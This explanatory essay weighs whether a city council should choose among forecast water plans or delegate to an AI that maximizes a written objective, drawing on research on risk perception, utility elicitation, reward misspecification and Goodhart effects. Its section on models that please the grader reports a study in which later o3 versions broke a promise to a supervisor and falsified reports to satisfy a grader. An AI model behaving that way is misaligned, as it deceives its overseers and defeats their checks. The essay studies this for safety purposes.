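Plan C has another advantage with people who learn from examples, because it gives a better result than A or B in 999 futures out of 1,000. In *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions*, Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2024) reported seven studies in which people learned about options by watching their outcomes. When people could compare the outcomes in pairs, they tended to choose whichever option won more pairs. This is usually the left-skewed option, meaning the one with many results slightly above its average and a few far below it. The effect also appeared without skewness. In one condition, the researchers gave two options the same bell-shaped distribution but arranged the pairs so that one option won 20 out of 30, and people favored it.

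When neither option won more often, people tended to choose right-skewed options instead, which have a few very good results. The researchers took this to be a real preference. In *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, Vanunu and Newell (2025) suggested that it arose because people had watched 30 pairs of payoffs and might remember only those with the largest differences. In their simulation, the right-skewed option won most of the remembered pairs if people recalled fewer than 10, and the left-skewed option won if they recalled more.

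In *Reply to Vanunu and Newell* (2025), Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens objected that people with such memories would choose the right-skewed option even when the other won more often, whereas their subjects had chosen the option that won more often. They agreed that the preference for right-skewed options needs more study, but that part of the disagreement concerns evenly matched options, so it doesn't affect Plan C, which nearly always wins. Council members who watched simulated futures side by side would probably favor C, unless the disaster appeared and stuck in their memories.

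### Too little worry and too much

Stating the probability solves the problem of missing samples, but people react to stated risks very differently. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At that probability, 0.01, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

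*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar result with large stakes and very small probabilities, where many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues (2000) did not find this split. Their subjects bought more insurance when a loss was larger or more likely, as standard theory predicts. If a council does split this way, its vote will depend on which group is larger, and perhaps no member will hold a view close to the expected loss.

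Some people don't use probabilities at all. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment on risky management decisions in which only 22% of subjects asked for any information about probability. In another group, which received precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned them when thinking aloud.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) calls this probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect*, he argues that people who feel strongly about an outcome focus on how bad it is and lose track of how likely it is. They may then demand expensive protection from a tiny risk. Neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a substantial risk as if it did not exist.

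Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, show the effect of a vivid description with an experiment. They asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Cancer risk | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, vivid description |
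|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in risk changed the payments about fourfold with the plain description and hardly at all with the vivid one. Some groups had fewer than 20 students, so the exact amounts are unreliable, but Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Their median subject would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The median payment to avoid a $20 penalty was 18 times as high at 99% as at 1%.

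Judging Plan C correctly requires far more precision than this. The council should reject it at 0.001 and accept it at 0.0005, a twofold difference. People who barely respond to a tenfold difference will probably vote the same way at both figures, so their vote will be wrong at one of them.

### Which presentations help

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) concluded in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, including comparison cases at other points on the scale. They had told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and compared this risk with others, such as death in a car accident. A water forecast could therefore place Plan C's risk between two hazards the council already knows, one more likely and one less. In their 2002 review, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues also recommend frequencies,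 such as "1 in 1,000", over decimals.

Adding up a risk over a longer period also makes people take it more seriously. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with real stakes in which people chose between a smaller, sure loss and the risk of a larger one. More people chose to protect themselves when they saw the risk for a longer period, and the effect did not shrink when they made repeated decisions and learned the outcome of each. However, people became less sensitive to the size of the probability when the period was long.

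In these experiments, success means that more people protect themselves. That makes sense for floods, because many people are underinsured. An estimated 17% of the residents worst hit by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. But in McClelland and colleagues' experiments, one group pays too little and the other too much, and stating the risk over a longer period would lead the second group to pay even more. A longer period would help the council notice Plan C's disaster, but it wouldn't show how much weight the disaster deserves.

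Letting people explore the forecast might also help them notice a rare disaster. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025), people who could choose which parts of a distribution to sample spent about 10% of their draws on outcomes with a 1% probability. A council that could ask for examples of the worst futures would probably find the disaster, but would also see it far more often than its probability warrants, so the display should keep showing the true probability.

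A more direct aid, which none of these experiments tested, is to print the break-even point, showing that Plan C beats Plan B only if the probability of the disaster is below about 1 in 1,600. The council can then compare the forecast probability with that threshold instead of relying on a feeling about either. But the software can calculate the threshold only if somebody has already put a value on the disaster.

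### The same disaster in a written objective

Under the delegation design, an AI that maximizes expected utility multiplies a rare disaster's value by its probability, so it neither ignores the disaster nor overweights it. The result is only as accurate as those two numbers. The table shows Plan C's average when each number is half or double the original figure.

| Value of the disaster | Probability 0.0005 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.002 |
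|---|---|---|---|
| −15,000 | 72 | 65 | 50 |
| −30,000 | 65 | 50 | 20 |
| −60,000 | 50 | 20 | −40 |

The AI picks Plan C in the three cases where the average is above 61, and Plan B in the others. At a probability of 0.001, it switches from Plan C to Plan B when the disaster's value falls below about −19,000. A council that wrote −18,000 when its considered view was −30,000 would therefore get Plan C instead of Plan B, and nothing in the AI's work would look like a mistake.

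The value people say they place on preventing a disaster varies by much more than that. If the law students cared only about the expected number of cancers, dividing their payments by the risk would give the value they placed on preventing one case. With the plain description, that value is $24 million at the higher risk and $59 million at the lower one. With the vivid description, it is $25 million and $211 million, so the highest value is almost nine times the lowest for the same disease. A council that based its objective on answers to questions like these could end up with either plan.

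Asking people directly how bad a disaster would be also has problems. The 2002 review describes an experiment on airport safety equipment in which one group put a value on saving 150 lives. Other groups valued saving a percentage of those 150 lives, and they gave higher values than the first group when the percentage was above 90, apparently because "98%" sounds like an excellent result. The method behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has people choose between gambles instead of asking them for such numbers. But to determine the value of Plan C's disaster, the gambles would need probabilities close to 0.999, where people's choices are least reliable.

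The written objective does have one practical advantage. The council can halve or double the value it assigns to the disaster and see whether the AI's recommendation changes. If it does, the council knows that value needs more work. A vote on the forecasts involves a similar judgment about the disaster, but nobody can vary that judgment separately.

### Objectives that look at the worst cases

A council that doesn't trust its figure for the disaster can write an objective that treats bad outcomes separately. A chance constraint limits how likely a bad outcome may be. For example, the AI might have to find the plan with the highest average among those with at most a 5% chance of ending below zero. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over some share of the worst outcomes. Plan C's worst 5% consists of the disaster, with a probability of 0.1%, and 4.9% in which the city gets 80,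 so its CVaR is

(0.001 × −30,000 + 0.049 × 80) / 0.05 = −521.6

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 61 | 49.92 |
| Chance of ending below 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 50 | −20 | −521.6 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 50 | −20 | −2,928 |

The 5% chance constraint rules out Plan B, whose bad outcome is mild but fairly common, and allows Plan C. The AI would then pick Plan A over Plan C by only 0.08 units, and it would pick C if the disaster were 1% less likely. The constraint also doesn't measure how bad the outcome is, since Plan C's chance of a bad outcome would still be 0.001 if the disaster meant a loss of 3 million units. A council can get a better result by limiting the chance of ending below −1,000 to 0.0005, which rules out C and leaves B as the best plan. But the council can only choose those two numbers well if it already has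 a disaster like this one in mind.

CVaR does take the size of the disaster into account, and it tolerates larger errors in the forecast. Plan C's average over the worst 5% stays below Plan B's unless the probability of disaster is under about 0.00017, a sixth of the forecast. With ordinary averages, Plan C ranks above Plan B once the probability falls below 0.00063. But CVaR is also more cautious. An AI that maximizes only the average of the worst 5% picks Plan A and gives up 11 units of average value. A compromise is to maximize the ordinary average while requiring the worst 5% to average at least −100, which rules out C and selects B.

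None of these objectives helps if the AI simulates too few futures for each plan. In a sample of 100 futures, the worst 5% is five futures, and nine times out of ten all five will have a value of 80 under Plan C. An AI that compares many plans this way will also tend to favor those whose disasters happened not to appear in the simulations.

### How well AI systems estimate small probabilities

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people, but the usual tests are a poor measure of their accuracy at probabilities near 0.001. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on 1,367 real events, and all the models it selected were better calibrated than the prediction market it used as a baseline. But if each event had had a true probability of 0.001, only one or two would have happened, too few to tell a good estimate from one that was wrong by half.

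Small average errors can also be large relative to a rare risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, to estimate how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity tasks. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. That is good for success rates spread between 0% and 100%, but an error of 1.6 points on Plan C's disaster would turn 0.1% into 1.7%.

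Training does little to correct a predictor's errors about rare disasters. Under the log score, a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.0005 to an event whose true probability is 0.001 loses about 0.0002 points per forecast on average. One that assigns 60% to heads on a fair coin toss loses about 0.02, a hundred times as much. A developer comparing two models' scores would therefore hardly notice which was more accurate about the disaster, even though the choice between Plans B and C depends on that accuracy.

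General forecasting skill may not carry over to extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute and UC Berkeley, tested language models on quantities that grow faster and faster but may abruptly change course, such as cases in an epidemic. More capable models made worse forecasts of the upper tail because they raised their highest estimates to follow aggressive extrapolations of past growth. The pattern appeared in simulated epidemics and in real data on COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. Giving the models knowledge of the subject did not reliably fix the problem.

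The more capable models scored worse than the less capable ones when the score included the tail. Grading the same forecasts only on whether a quantity would pass a single conventional threshold hid this problem, because the more capable models then scored better. The study covers one kind of process, and its models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026. But the errors grew with capability, so a council shouldn't assume that a newer model is free of them.

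Researchers have studied much smaller probabilities in one special case, the chance that a language model produces some rare, undesirable output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes flaws in how such estimates have been graded. Earlier measures use the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate, so they are undefined when a method returns zero, which often happens when it uses too few samples. An earlier fix requires knowing the true probabilities, which are unavailable outside the laboratory. Some methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events.

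One approach in that paper breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For the water plan, the AI might estimate the chance of an extreme storm, then the chance that such a storm overfills the reservoir, then the chance that an overfull reservoir breaks the dam. If each is 0.1, the product is 0.001. With 1,000 simulations of each step, the typical error in the product would ideally be about 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 simulations of the whole event. Engineers can also check some steps against records, since storms are common enough to count, but they will have far fewer records of overfull reservoirs. If the chain leaves out a way the dam can fail, running more simulations won't correct the estimate.

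## What goes wrong when people write an objective

Even a perfect estimate of how likely the dam is to fail would not measure how bad the failure would be. Under the delegation design, people have to supply that number. They can make mistakes in working out what they value, turning it into a rule, and testing the rule.

### Asking people for their utilities

Decision analysts usually measure a person's utility function much as the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs it, by having the person compare a sure amount S with a gamble that pays G with probability p and L otherwise. The analyst fixes three of these quantities and asks what value of the fourth would make the two options equally good. At that point

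u(S) = p × u(G) + (1 − p) × u(L)

In the certainty-equivalence method, the person states S, and in the probability-equivalence method, they state p. Someone with a settled utility function would reveal the same function either way.

*Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) sorts 28 utility functions from earlier studies by the method used to obtain them. Each function covers outcomes below and above a target, such as a particular return on an investment.

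| Method | Below the target | Above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence (17 functions) | 16 risk-seeking | 13 risk-averse |
| Probability equivalence (11 functions) | 9 risk-averse | 8 risk-seeking |

The two methods mostly led to opposite conclusions about people's attitudes to risk. The studies had different subjects, which might explain some of the difference. But the same researchers also ran their own experiments, published in 1982 as *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, and found that certainty-equivalence questions generally biased people toward more risk-seeking answers. That fits the table's results below the target but not those above it, so an analyst can't remove the bias by always adjusting in one direction. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) found that the direction of the bias depends on the probability in the gamble, the gap between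 its outcomes, and whether people first see a number that anchors their answer.

A small inconsistency in the council's answers can decide which water plan the AI picks. Suppose an analyst asks the council what guaranteed value would be as good as Plan B, which gives 70 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The council answers 55, so an AI using that answer picks B over Plan A's guaranteed 50. If the analyst instead asks what probability of getting 70 rather than −20 would be as good as a guaranteed 50, the council might answer 0.92. Plan B offers only 0.9, so the AI now picks A.

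People seem more consistent when they judge outcomes directly, without gambles. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987), people judged the results of air pollution policies by their cost and by the illness and deaths that remained. Their judgments were quite reliable over two weeks. This is encouraging for a council with a similar task, although people can be consistently biased.

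### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Another way to get numbers is to ask people what an option is worth. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

- a 97% chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
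- a 31% chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50

The bets are worth $3.85 and $3.93 on average. In pairs like this, people who chose the bet with the likely win often put a higher price on the bet with the large win. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did so every time they chose the likely win.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had done this repeatedly. The student chose between a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. Both bets were worth about 385 points on average. The student chose the first bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, the student said the bids and choices were satisfactory. Someone who acted on both the choices and the prices could buy the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, sell that for 400,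 and end up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward. If they adjust too little, they overprice bets with large prizes. They don't need a starting number to choose between two bets.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their own series of experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted despite their changes to the method (Collins and James 2015). Cox and Grether later made reversals less common by having people set prices in markets with several participants. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether 1993) also found that tasks based on choices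 produced fewer reversals than tasks based on prices, both in markets and when people decided alone.

People can therefore choose one option but put a higher number on another. A council might vote for Plan A but give Plan B the higher score, and an AI that maximizes the score would then build the plan the council voted against. The reversals don't show which answer is the mistake, since the two bets are worth almost the same. But they do suggest that a council that needs numbers should derive them from choices instead of asking for them directly.

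### Experts who know the goal still miswrite it

People can write an incorrect objective even when the goal is clear. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much reward each event earns. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience or training in the field an hour to write a reward function for a simple simulated creature. More than half were PhD students.

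The creature lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. Participants set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked. But 97% of participants added rewards for other things, and 53% ended up with a reward function whose best strategy was not the intended one.

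The usual cause was rating how good each state was on its own, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Each rating is reasonable for its state, but the program adds them up over the whole run. The creature could score best by staying at the water and drinking forever, collecting 0.3 points at most steps instead of risking a walk back from the food while thirsty. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

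Testing missed many of these errors because it covered too few situations. Of the final reward functions, 83% led to the right strategy when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a remedy for this kind of failure. Its AI treats a written reward as evidence of what the person who wrote it wanted in the situations they had in mind, and avoids risks in unfamiliar ones.

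Participants also fitted their reward functions to the learning program they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard learning program. One person's discarded function scored 138,092 with such a program, while the submitted one scored 1,031. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, changing one setting of the learning program almost completely reshuffled their ranking. An objective that a council tuned by watching one AI system may therefore work badly with the next.

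These participants spent an hour on a toy problem. A city would spend longer writing an objective, which would presumably catch some errors. But the participants knew exactly what the creature was supposed to achieve, whereas a city council would first have to work out what it wants to achieve.

### Cars that should have stayed parked

Published reward functions, which researchers had more time to refine, contain similar errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

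Knox and colleagues then asked how many crashes each reward function would tolerate. They used the same equation that analysts use to measure utilities, with staying parked as the sure option and driving as the gamble:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip, and p is the share of trips that must succeed before driving scores as well as staying parked. Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −900. Then p is 0.9, so driving scores better than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in ten. If each trip is 10 km long, that means a crash about every 95 km. For driving to score better only when the car averages at least 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 1 million. The rarer a disaster is supposed to be, the larger its penalty has to be,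 and few people would guess that a crash should count 10,000 times as much as a successful trip.

None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Designers also have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because a car that is penalized heavily for every crash while it is still learning to drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

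Other errors came from rewarding a method instead of a result. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing lane changes. A lane-change penalty applies even when the car is moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Omissions are also errors. An objective that leaves out passenger comfort gives a smooth ride and a violent one the same score.

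Knox and colleagues' test works because people find it much easier to say which of two trips is better than to score either one. A council could check its objective by choosing between some pairs of plans and seeing whether the objective ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops this idea into a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of outcomes. It warns that the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The test is therefore most useful for pairs with an obvious answer, such as a crash and a parked car. For pairs as hard as the lotteries in Enke and Shubatt's experiment, if the person and the objective disagree, the person might be the one who is wrong.

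### Objectives in ordinary language

AI can now do much of the work of turning a goal into a reward function. Someone describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model writes several reward functions, trains a simulated robot with each, and revises the best one. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), such reward functions are typically far better than those people write. The study compared six such methods and developed two better ones.

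Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so in the way they expected. No method did well on both ratings in simulations of humanoid robots and of robots that care for patients. For walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

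The problem lay partly with the language models and partly with the benchmark, whose own reward was a poor statement of what "walk" means. The researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backward and one that made it rock in place, and these earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the trained robots did.

The study was small, and the two raters agreed less about whether a movement was natural than about whether the robot had completed the task (correlations of 0.54 and 0.83). But its explanation would also apply to a city. A task description usually covers what to achieve and leaves out most of how to achieve it. A council that asks for "enough clean water at the lowest cost" has not mentioned noise, fish or the families who live where the reservoir would go. A capable language model could guess that these matter, but the researchers expect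 stronger methods to widen the gap between scores and intended behavior unless the objective or the feedback covers that behavior.

Using a second model as a judge did not reliably close the gap. In the study, one judge scored videos whose camera angle hid the outcome that mattered, and the researchers found the problem only when they watched the videos themselves.

### Models that learn to please the grader

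Training can also give an AI a different aim from the one in its written objective. Developers train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so developers cannot distinguish them with ordinary tests.

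Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. A model that cares what its leaders want should be more honest after training on the first set than on the second, while a model that cares about the grader should be less honest.

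In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version therefore followed the grader far more closely than the early one. In one example, it recalled that the leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure, but worked out that the grader would run tests on the code. It then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

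The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or company leaders, or with an invented European law. Training made little difference in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that the later versions were not simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others. o3 is also much older than the strongest models of late 2026, and safety training might reduce the effect.

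Writing down the right values is therefore not enough for a council. If the AI learned during training to satisfy whoever checks its work, it will follow the written objective where it predicts a check, and perhaps not elsewhere. The choice design has a similar weakness if developers train the predictor with rewards, since the predictor could learn to write forecasts that its grader likes. Bengio's Predictor avoids such rewards for a similar reason.

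### The case for stating values in advance

Despite these errors, people may still express their values better in a rule than in their choices. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are reasonably good at defining rational principles but bad at following them. For example, most people agree that preferences should be transitive, yet many studies have found people breaking this rule, especially when they have many options and the situation keeps changing. An AI that learned from their choices would learn the same inconsistencies.

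A principle can also improve how an analyst asks questions. If the council prefers the first of three plans to the second and the second to the third, the analyst can infer that it prefers the first to the third. This reduces the number of questions and prevents a circular ranking, but one wrong answer can make every comparison the analyst infers from it wrong too.

Rodemann and colleagues support their argument with a test on computer-generated text. They compared two methods of picking each next word from an older language model. The first method's text scored higher on similarity to human writing, while the second's scored higher on a measure based on stated principles (coherence and little repetition). Human judges preferred the second method's text for coherence 66% of the time and for fluency 59% of the time. This shows that imitating what people do can be worse than following what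 they say they value, but it is one example from a field where quality is easy to judge.

The argument works better for the form of an objective than for its numbers. Nearly everyone can agree that preferences should not be circular, or that a plan that is better in every respect should win. But the council can't use such principles to work out whether the disaster in Plan C should count as −18,000 or −30,000, and the AI picks a different plan depending on which number it is given.

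Another advantage of a written objective is that other people can read it. Rodemann and colleagues point out that stated principles make an AI system more transparent than values it has absorbed from thousands of human judgments, because nobody can separate those values from the rest of what it learned. The record of a vote may not include the reasons for it, but if a council publishes a figure for the value of a river, residents can argue about that figure and the next council can reuse or change it.

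### Values that do not fit on one scale

An objective that gives each outcome a single number assumes that the council can compare everything it cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) disputes this, arguing that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. It argues that a person can then be rational without having a complete ranking of outcomes, which a utility function requires.

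Suppose the council cannot say whether cheap water or a living river is better. If the two were equal, making the water slightly cheaper would make it the better option. If the council still cannot decide, the options were not equal, and giving them the same number would misrepresent its values. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people those systems affect.

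Choosing among predicted outcomes also requires the council to weigh the river against the price, but only for the plans it is shown. An objective sets a general exchange rate between the two, which the AI applies to cases the council never considered.

Combining the values of several people is difficult under either design. Suppose a third of the council ranks the water plans A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Although each member is consistent, the council as a whole fails the one condition in Hudson's version of the choice design that rules out circular rankings. Rodemann and colleagues cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of weak conditions. They suggest also recording how strongly people prefer one option to another.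 A written objective can use that information directly, but an ordinary vote discards it.

### The right values with someone else's beliefs

Abram Demski argues in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that even if the council could write down its utility function perfectly, an AI maximizing it could still do something the council firmly opposes, because the AI would weigh the possible outcomes by its own probabilities, not the council's. In Demski's main example, the AI thinks a plan will probably go well, people think it will probably go badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that maximizes their utilities goes ahead. Demski would prefer an AI that takes the action people would want it to take, given their beliefs as well as their values.

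A small disagreement about the chance of disaster is enough to make the AI and the council prefer different plans. Even if both value the disaster at −30,000, an AI that puts its chance at 0.0005 would pick Plan C, while a council that puts it at 0.001 would want Plan B.

Demski adds that choices alone cannot separate a person's beliefs from their values. A council that believes the risk is 0.001 and values the disaster at −30,000 gives Plan C almost the same average as one that believes the risk is 0.0005 and values the disaster at −60,000. An analyst who sees only their votes can't tell the two councils apart. Stating the probability in each question helps only if the people answering believe it.

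A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner doesn't know this and would rather it didn't. On this view, Demski's examples show only that an AI with poor beliefs makes poor decisions. Demski replied that an owner who trusts the AI's judgment about lotteries would approve of the purchase, and that an owner with good reason to distrust that judgment should not want the AI to act on it.

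Plan C leaves the city about 4 units better off than Plan B if the AI's lower figure is right, but about 11 units worse off if the council's figure is right. The council should therefore accept Plan C only if it is more than about 74% sure that the AI's figure is correct. The council can make that judgment when it reads the forecast under the choice design, but under the delegation design the AI acts on its own figure unless the council has told it when to stop and ask.

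## How strongly each design selects for human error

A council that misjudges some plans may suffer little harm if it considers only three. But if an AI searches a million plans for the one that looks best to the council, or scores highest on its written objective, it will probably find one that is overrated. The harm from an error therefore depends on both its size and how strongly the search selects for it.

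### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose each option has a true value V and an apparent value V + e, where e is the person's evaluation error under the choice design and the objective's specification error under the delegation design. The person or the AI picks, from n options, the one with the highest apparent value. In the simplest model, V and e are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

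Apparent values then have a variance of 2, so the winner's expected apparent value is √2 × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Because V and e vary equally, each accounts for half of the winner's apparent value on average:

expected overestimate = √2 × m(n) / 2 ≈ 0.71 × m(n)

The values of m(n) below follow from the figures and formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

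| Options searched | m(n) | Winner's apparent value | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The errors average zero across all the options, but the winner's error is usually positive because an error in an option's favor helps it win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, quoted on the EA Forum, three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, yet the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors then change the choice less often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction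 to some of the figures left this pattern unchanged.

Their remedy is to move each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and to move unreliable estimates further. In the simple model, this halves every apparent value, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same winner. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, a plan with an apparent value of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while a plan with an apparent value of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.6. A council using this method has to know how large its errors typically are.

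### Whether a longer search still helps

In the simple model, the winner's true value grows as fast as the overestimate. The best-looking of a million options is worth 3.4 on average, compared with 0.7 for the best-looking of four, so a council with errors like these should prefer the longer search even though its winner will fall further short of the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general rule for normal errors, in which the real share of the winner's apparent value is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)). Even if the errors had nine times the variance of the true values, the best-looking of a million options would still be worth 1.5 on average.

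The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of overrating an option by more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among a million options, the largest error will probably exceed 1,000, while the true values will span only about 10. The winner then depends almost entirely on the errors, so its true value is close to that of an option picked at random.

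*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The paper considers accepting only options whose apparent value exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light enough tails, the expected true value of the accepted options rises without limit, as long as true values have no upper bound. If the errors are independent but heavy-tailed, and the true values have much lighter tails, the expected true value falls back to the average of all the options. In that case, a moderate search does better than a very short or very long one.

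Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score highly on it. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the language model from its original behavior. The limit may not help against heavy-tailed errors, because the language model can get a very high average score by very rarely producing a wildly overrated answer, which hardly changes its overall behavior. When the researchers checked how two small reward models scored tens of thousands of texts, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. However, their reassuring result assumes that errors don't depend on the true values, and they expect that in practice they do.

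That dependence can make a long search worse than picking at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example where the worst options tend to have the largest errors. As the search selects more strongly for apparent value, the true value of what it finds falls toward zero, the lowest possible in the example.

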